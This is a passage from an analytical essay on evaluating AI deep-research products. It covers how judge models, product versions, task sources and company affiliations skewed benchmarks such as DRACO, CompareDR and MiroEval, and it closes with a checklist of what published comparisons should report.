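Random variation in grading looks like a weak explanation for the remaining difference, because the ranking never changed when Wang and colleagues graded their reports three times. The choice of judge probably isn't the main reason either, because Gemini still came first in DeepResearchEval and apparently last of four in CompareDR when another company's judge was used. CompareDR's weights don't explain Gemini's place near the bottom, since it came seventh or eighth on all five component scores.

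The remaining differences are the model, the tasks, the scoring criteria and a year of progress by rivals. Gemini ran on a Pro model in the first study and a Flash model in the second. The first study's tasks came from a language model, which invented 50 professionals and wrote requests for them, while the second took its tasks from three other benchmarks. These all changed at once, so the table can't show how much each change contributed. To separate the effect of the model from that of the tasks, someone would have to run Gemini with a Pro model and with 3.7 Flash on both sets of tasks, in the same week and with the same grading.

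Huang and colleagues collected scores from ten earlier benchmarks, choosing measures similar to their own. Seven of the ten tested both Gemini's and OpenAI's research products, and Gemini scored higher in five and OpenAI in two. This isn't reliable evidence that Gemini's product is better, because at least three of those five benchmarks used a Gemini model as judge.

The collection also shows how much a product's results depend on the measure. On the Wiki Live Challenge benchmark, moving from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro raised one of the product's scores from 59.9 to 67.1 and lowered another from 30.8 to 28.8. Huang and colleagues caution that the studies differ in tools, budgets, model versions and definitions. Their collection is useful for finding results that only one benchmark supports, but averaging its ranks would make little sense.

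### When a competitor runs the test

Perplexity ran *DRACO* and came first, so a reader has reason to be careful. *DRACO* discloses where its tasks came from and how the rubrics were tested on Perplexity's own product. Perplexity released the tasks, and the grading software is public. Perplexity ranked first with all three judge models, which came from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its lead over the best outside system was 10.7 points with the Gemini judge, 7.7 with GPT-5.2 and 5.4 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Perplexity chose Gemini as the main judge based on an internal study.

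The choice of versions is a bigger concern. Perplexity tested its live product, running on Opus 4.6, against a June 2025 version of OpenAI's agent and a December 2025 version of Google's. OpenAI beat Perplexity on the first measure listed in six of the seven benchmarks in Huang and colleagues' collection that tested both companies, but those benchmarks used older versions of Perplexity's product. In Huang and colleagues' own 2026 test, o3 led Perplexity by about three points, but they used Perplexity's API agent, which may differ from the one on its website. Perplexity's lead could be real and recent. An outsider could check this by running current versions of all the products on the same tasks and watching for contamination, since the tasks are now public.

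CompareDR has a closer connection to one of the agents it compares. Eight of its nine authors list Meituan as an affiliation on the first page, and the first four are also the first four names on Meituan's technical report on LongCat-DeepResearch, which came second in the comparison. CompareDR also provides code and data, and describes keeping the report texts, raw judgments and failure logs.

Those records could help explain why LongCat scored much higher in the main table than in the separate set of reports that the team used for its human comparisons. Its readability score, for example, is 66.6 in the main table and 33.0 in the separate set. Five of the six rivals that appear in both sets have identical scores, to two decimal places, for meeting the request, a measure that depends on each report alone. Both sets therefore apparently include the same reports from those five rivals, while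 the main table uses new and much better reports from LongCat.

If one company can replace its reports and the others can't, the comparison favours that company, even if it has a good reason, such as a new version of LongCat. A reader would want to know when the team generated each set of reports and whether it had seen scores for the first set before producing the second.

An outsider could settle much of this by generating new LongCat reports from an ordinary account, without repeating the whole evaluation. When the team simulated adding a new system, comparing it with only two existing ones per task cut the extra grading tokens by 64% and changed the new system's total by an average of 0.3 points. People who don't work for Meituan should also compare some of the new reports with ChatGPT's without knowing which is which.

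*MiroEval* also checks whether the source of its tasks affected the ranking. MiroMind, whose own agent came first, based half of the text-only tasks on requests from internal tests of its system. Software wrote the other half from current web trends. The team reports that the ranking stayed stable across the two sources, so the tasks based on its own tests probably didn't decide the result. But both halves relied on the same company, software and judges, so this check can't replace an outside one.

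### Whether as-deployed comparisons are worth running

A strict critic might say that only matched-tools tests are science, because an experiment should change one thing at a time and be repeatable. An as-deployed comparison changes everything at once, and the company may replace the product before anyone tries to repeat the test.

A bank comparing research agents can learn which one gets the figures right without knowing why. Drug trials can similarly show whether patients recover, even when doctors don't fully understand how the drug works.

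The objection about repeating the test is more serious, because a research agent, unlike a drug, may change after the trial. Saved outputs partly solve this problem. Nobody can rerun last autumn's Gemini, but anyone who has its reports can grade them again, check their citations and dispute the result.

Matched-tools tests can also mislead a buyer. Qwen3.8 Max does much worse with its own company's web search than its DRBench Pro score in the shared harness would suggest. Only a test of whole products could have shown that ChatGPT's ordinary search did better than its research mode, as it did in both FutureSearch's benchmark and Sargent's heat-pump trial.

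Comparing products as deployed is therefore useful for choosing one, provided that the evaluator treats the result as specific to the date of the test. A claim about the underlying models should also hold in other harnesses, so the critic is right to demand matched tools for it.

### What to report

A published comparison should include at least the following:

- **The exact claim.** For example: "In the first week of November 2026, ChatGPT deep research gave the right figure in 18 of 20 runs of this task, and Gemini in 11."
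- **Versions and dates.** Copy each label word for word and give the dates of the first and last runs. When Baidu's DuMate displayed no version, Wu and colleagues labelled its reports with the dates on which they were generated, which is a good substitute.
- **Settings.** Include the effort level for every product. CompareDR lists "xhigh" for GPT-6 and "max" for Claude Opus 5, but no level for Gemini 3.7 Flash.
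- **All runs, including failures.** Give the number of runs started, finished, refused and repeated, and the wording of any changed request. In CompareDR, MiniMax's agent refused one task, a contributor reworded the request, and the new wording is lost.
- **Graders.** Say who they were, who employs them, what they could see and how often they agreed. For a judge model, give the version and its instructions.
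- **Uncertainty.** Give an interval and say what it covers. The margins in *DRACO* are all below one point, but they come from grading the same reports five times, so they leave out variation between runs and between tasks.
- **Funding and interests.** Say who paid for the work and the accounts, whether any author works for a company in the comparison, and whether any company saw the results before publication.
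- **Released outputs.** Publish the task, key, rubric, reports and individual grades as far as the terms allow, and list anything that is missing. If the task has to stay private for later tests, say who else has seen it and can confirm the scores.
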